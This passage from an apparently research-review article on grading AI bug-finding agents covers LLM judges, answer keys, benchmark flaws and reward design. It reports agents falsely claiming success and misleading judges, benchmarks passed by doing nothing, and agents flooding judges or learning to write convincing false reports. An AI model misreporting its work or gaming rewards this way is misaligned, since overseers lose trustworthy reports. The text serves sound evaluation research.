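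Both automatic methods could also change rankings. On WebArena, a set of self-hosted websites, the experts judged that GPT-4o completed 42.3% of its tasks and Qwen2.5-VL 33.3%. Their completion rates were 25.6% and 29.5% under the rules, and 50.0% and 52.6% under a GPT-4o judge. Both methods therefore ranked Qwen higher, although by small margins on no more than 100 tasks.

These judges are old models, and deciding whether an agent completed a task is different from deciding whether it found a bug. But newer models did little better when Chen and colleagues had them judge whole bug-hunting trajectories. GUIJudge, which first selects the relevant part of the run, was much more precise. How a judge receives the evidence seems to matter a great deal. More evidence isn't always better: in the web study, a GPT-4o mini judge had a precision of 64.5% with a screenshot of the final page, but 62.1%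 when it also received a text description of the page's structure.

#### Judges that find faults in correct code

A judge that is too critical causes a different problem. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five language models on more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution. The models had to judge whether a solution met the task's requirements, and they could not run the code.

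On one group of tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs when it had to answer only yes or no, 58.5% when it also had to explain its answer, and 73.2% when it had to explain and propose a fix. The share of buggy programs it accepted fell from 2.4% to zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rejection rate for correct programs rose less on the same tasks, from 26.2% to 36.0%, but one open model, Mistral Small 3.1, rejected fewer correct programs when it had to explain its answer.

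For a judge of bug reports, rejecting correct code would mean confirming a bug that doesn't exist. If GPT-4o made errors at the same rates on the 100 unlisted reports from the earlier example, 30 of them real, it would accept about 48 with the simplest prompt, and 38% of those would be false. With the longest prompt it would accept about 81, and 63% would be false. A judge of actual bug reports might do better because it has a specific claim to check. Organisers who ask their judge for an explanation to make it more careful should still test whether this makes it accept more false reports.

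Of the models' 4,190 wrong rejections, 48% claimed an error in the program's logic, often without an example that would show it. Another 14% relied on a requirement the model had invented. As a remedy, Jin and Chen propose running tests on both the original program and the model's suggested fix, so that the verdict depends on what the programs do. The instructions for judges in *PROBE* similarly require a working demonstration of each bug on an input that a real user could supply.

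#### Persuasive reports and familiar models

The web agents sometimes misled their judges. In one run, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. In another, an agent opened the wrong product but described it as the item in the second row and second column, and the judge accepted the description. A bug report is also an agent's account of its own run, so a confident but false report could mislead a judge in the same way.

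Chen and colleagues tested a simple version of this problem by giving GUIJudge the original reports and criteria but removing the part of each trajectory that showed the defect. GUIJudge credited no detections, so a report alone was not enough to earn credit. The test doesn't cover the harder case, in which the evidence is genuine but the agent describes it misleadingly.

The Awuni and Pombal studies discussed in connection with BugGym found that judges favour their own model family. *PROBE* partly protects against this by requiring models from two developers to agree on every conclusive verdict. Its panel starts with one OpenAI model and one Google model. If they disagree, an Anthropic model and another OpenAI model decide, and if those two also disagree, the finding counts as inconclusive.

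A judge's reliability can also depend on the language of the text. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (Katzy, Huang and colleagues, 2026), people labeled 12,500 model-written code comments in Dutch, English, Greek, Polish and Chinese. Language-model judges agreed with the human labels more than any other automatic method, but they were too critical and their reliability varied between languages. A judge that works well on English bug reports may therefore need a separate check before it grades reports in other languages.

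### Fixed references fail too

Grades can be wrong even when they come from an answer key or a stored test. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* and applied it to ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. Such benchmarks typically compare an agent's result with stored tests, answers or end states.

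In seven of the ten benchmarks, a passing grade did not reliably mean that the agent had completed the task. Seven also had flawed tasks, such as ones an agent could pass without the skill the benchmark was meant to measure. In the airline tasks of τ-bench, some customers ask for impossible things, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that did nothing passed these tasks and scored 38%, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. On another benchmark, SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% without solving anything.

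The same kind of check can overestimate or underestimate agents' performance. Zhu and colleagues found that faulty text matching in WebArena overestimated it by 5.2%, while the expert labels in the web study showed that the benchmark's rules missed many real successes.

If a benchmark counts silence on supposedly clean software as a success, an agent that never files a report gets a perfect score on that part. BugGym avoids this by leaving precision undefined for an agent that files nothing. An agent can also try to game a benchmark by reporting everything, and one item on the checklist is whether a benchmark can withstand an agent that lists all possible answers. Organisers can test for both problems by running one agent that stays silent and another that files the same stock complaints about every screen.

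Language models can also help find errors in a benchmark. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, a tool that uses them to check each task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and software environment against each other. BenchGuard found 12 errors, later confirmed by the benchmark's creators, in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped review. In one error, the task's instructions required a list of drugs in a chemical notation, but the grading script searched for the name "Foscarnet".

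The researchers also tested BenchGuard on 50 bioinformatics tasks in which experts had independently corrected 24 problems. Five models together identified 20 of them for less than $15, while the best single model identified 13. The models filed 383 findings, including repeats, so people still had to sort through them.

BenchGuard also finds bugs and is graded against an incomplete answer key. In one task, all five models noticed that the reference solution dropped two samples without any instruction to do so. The experts had not recorded this problem, so the finding counted as a mismatch. Tu and colleagues therefore describe their score as agreement with the experts rather than true precision. Their result on ScienceAgentBench has the same weakness as GBQA's key, because the 12 errors came from BenchGuard's own audit and exclude any that the audit missed.

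### Repeatability and comparison over time

A fixed key keeps scores stable even when an agent's findings vary between runs. *PROBE* ran Muse Spark 1.3 five times and GPT-5.6 Luna ten times, and recall had a standard deviation of less than 0.7 percentage points. But on average, another run repeated only 63% of Muse Spark's findings and 57% of Luna's. A closed-set benchmark therefore gives a reliable score for an agent but a poor idea of which bugs its next run will find. In open-set evaluation, the judge has a different set of reports to assess after each run, and the judge's own inconsistency adds to the variation.

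Fixed keys also make it easier to compare agents tested months apart, as long as the software, the key and the matcher stay the same. The comparison becomes less informative once the best agents find nearly everything on the key. Open-set scores can keep rising as agents improve, but they can also change when the judge does. If a company retires the model that serves as the judge, the replacement may accept more or fewer reports, and a new agent may seem better or worse as a result.

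Saving the evidence makes this manageable. When play ends, BugGym seals the reports, screenshots, logs and trajectories and records a digital fingerprint of each file. The organisers could have a new judge grade the old material so that all agents are compared under one judge. If that is too expensive, both judges could grade the same random sample to measure how far their verdicts differ. For a replay, the organisers also have to keep a working copy of the software and its data.

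### Cost

Most of the cost of an answer key comes before any agent runs, while the cost of judging unlisted reports grows with their number. The agents in *PROBE*'s main results filed about 69,000 reports in 14 configurations. At the prices given earlier, comparing them all with the key costs roughly $350 to $550, while confirming each one at Veritas's cost per candidate would cost about $124,000. The second figure is only a rough guide, but the difference may explain why the researchers sent the panel only 100 findings from each of nine models.

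A more expensive grader isn't necessarily better. Yao and colleagues tried three verifiers on SWEeper-Bench. The most expensive cost $3.84 per task, 24 times as much as the default, but its pass rates were at most 0.7 points closer to the ideal. The default was good enough because each test has a script and explicit conditions for passing. A judge without these has to infer them, so the choice of model probably matters more.

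Written criteria and properties fall between these extremes. Somebody has to write them for each app, as with a key, but they can then be used to grade defects that nobody had found at the time. Whether this is worth the effort depends on how long the software stays the same and how many agents the organisers test.

### Memorised keys and flooded judges

An agent can score well on a public answer key by remembering it. Bugs from GitHub come with public reports and fixes, which language models may have read during training. *PROBE* tested for this by comparing bugs that maintainers fixed earlier with bugs they fixed later. A model that remembered fixes should do better on the earlier bugs, but the comparison showed no detectable advantage. Three of the ten models came out after the last fix and had no published training cutoff, so the test could not rule out memorisation for them.

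Other projects create new defects. *GameXpert-Bench* (2026) found signs of contamination in a pilot on 50 open-source games, so it switched to proprietary games with injected bugs. *WitnessGym* (2026) injects new bugs into real projects and keeps a program for each that checks whether the failure occurs. In both cases, a model can't have read about the bugs before the benchmark appeared, but this protection starts to weaken after publication. *GameXpert-Bench* also advertises that its tests are free of judge bias. Running stored tests does have this advantage, but they can't count a bug that nobody injected.

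Open-set evaluation has no key to memorise, although an agent can still look up or remember a known bug, as some did on MobileCybench. An agent can game it more directly by submitting many false reports. If the judge accepts 10% of false reports, an agent that adds 1,000 of them gains about 100 undeserved credits. This raises its count of unlisted findings but usually lowers its augmented precision, so publishing the two together exposes the problem. MobileCybench avoids it by accepting only one submission per run.

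Replay is a good defence against confidently worded false reports, because wording can't make a failure recur. It doesn't stop an agent from filing many trivial failures, and it doesn't establish that the behaviour was wrong, so graders still need deduplication and a clear definition of a defect.

### Grades as training rewards

Errors that only make a ranking less clear can do more harm when developers use the grades to train agents. Rejection fine-tuning, for example, trains an agent on those of its own runs that a judge accepts. Lù and colleagues warn that if the judge's precision is 70%, three in ten of the training examples would show the agent failing. A judge that misses successes does less harm, because the developer loses some useful examples but doesn't add bad ones.

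In reinforcement learning, the agent adapts to whatever earns a reward. Suppose it gains one point for each accepted report and loses $c$ points for each rejected one. The expected reward for a false report is

$$b - c(1-b)$$

which is negative only if $c$ is greater than $b/(1-b)$. If the judge accepts 10% of false reports, a penalty of 0.12 points is enough to discourage them. If it accepts 73%, as GPT-4o's error rate with the longest prompt would imply, the penalty has to exceed 2.7 points. The agent would then also avoid many real but doubtful defects. And $b$ may not stay constant, because training can teach the agent to write false reports that the judge finds convincing.

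A reward based only on an answer key is harder to game with persuasive wording, but if unmatched reports lose points, the agent learns to withhold real defects. By the estimates in *PROBE*, even an agent that reported exactly the bugs maintainers will fix within five to ten years would lose points on more than half of its reports.

Training on matches could still move agents towards the maintainers' priorities. Maintainers' fixes are evidence of which bugs matter to them, and agents tend to report a different mix. In *PROBE*, wrong calculations or comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' findings but 9.9% of the bugs maintainers fixed. Missing support for some variant of a valid input made up 7.7% of the findings but 18.0% of the fixes. Giving unmatched reports no reward, instead of a penalty, would avoid punishing correct ones, but the agent would then have no reason to hold back false ones.

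### Fixed recall beside audited precision

The evidence favours combining the two approaches. Measuring recall requires a fixed set of defects, while measuring precision requires someone to look at the reports that match none of them. BugGym already publishes recall on planted bugs alongside augmented precision, but it lacks a published human check of the judge. In Active-SWE, Li and colleagues grade the repair of recorded bugs separately from the discovery of others.

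A benchmark could add one as follows:

1. It calculates recall from a fixed set of planted or known defects and never adds unlisted findings to that set.
2. It merges duplicates and, where possible, replays the reports that match nothing.
3. A judge with access to criteria, a specification or the source code sorts these reports into accepted and rejected ones.
4. People who can't see the judge's verdicts check a random sample from each pile.
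5. The organisers estimate augmented precision from the human verdicts and publish it with its margin of error, the total number of reports and the number of distinct unlisted defects.

Suppose an agent files 400 reports, of which 240 match the key. The judge accepts 100 of the other 160 and rejects 60. On the judge's word alone, augmented precision would be 340/400, or 85%. People check 50 of the accepted reports and find 40 real, and they check 30 of the rejected ones and find three real. The estimated number of real unlisted reports is

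$$100 \times \frac{40}{50} + 60 \times \frac{3}{30} = 86$$

so augmented precision is 326/400, or 81.5%, with a 95% margin of about 3.2 points. Checking 80 of the 160 reports at random, without the judge, would have given a margin of about 4.4 points.

In this design, the final estimate uses only human verdicts, so the judge's mistakes don't bias it. The margin of error shrinks as the judge gets better at separating real reports from false ones. A poor judge wastes some of the checking effort but can't skew the result towards its own model family. The organisers also have to sample the reports the judge rejected, or they would miss the real defects among them.

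### Objections to the combined design

The audit's reliability depends on its reviewers. In the study of Python packages, two of the researchers judged the same bug reports and agreed only weakly before discussing them. Two reviewers per report and a written standard would help, but they would also take more work. The paid experts in that study needed an hour per report. At that rate, 80 checks take two working weeks of reviewer time with one reviewer per report and four with two.

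Unlike writing an answer key, checking unmatched reports continues after the benchmark opens, because every new agent brings new ones. The organisers can reduce this work by keeping a second list of reports that aren't in the key but that people have already confirmed or rejected. A matcher can then settle repeats with little effort. The second list should affect only precision, since counting its entries towards recall would favour the agents that helped to build it, as a pooled key does.

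Another objection is that the two scores describe different sets of defects. An agent might find most of the planted bugs but few natural ones, or the reverse, and neither recall nor augmented precision would show it. Combining them into an F1 makes this harder to see, and padding a submission with real but trivial defects can raise the F1. Keeping the scores separate avoids these problems with F1 but doesn't give readers a single ranking.

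Finally, augmented precision counts every real defect as a success. *PROBE* estimates that more than two thirds of the valid bugs the agents reported would remain unfixed for at least ten years at the maintainers' current pace. Some may be important bugs that nobody has noticed, while others may not be worth anyone's time. For each report they check, human reviewers could also decide whether they would send it to the maintainers, as the researchers in the Python study did.
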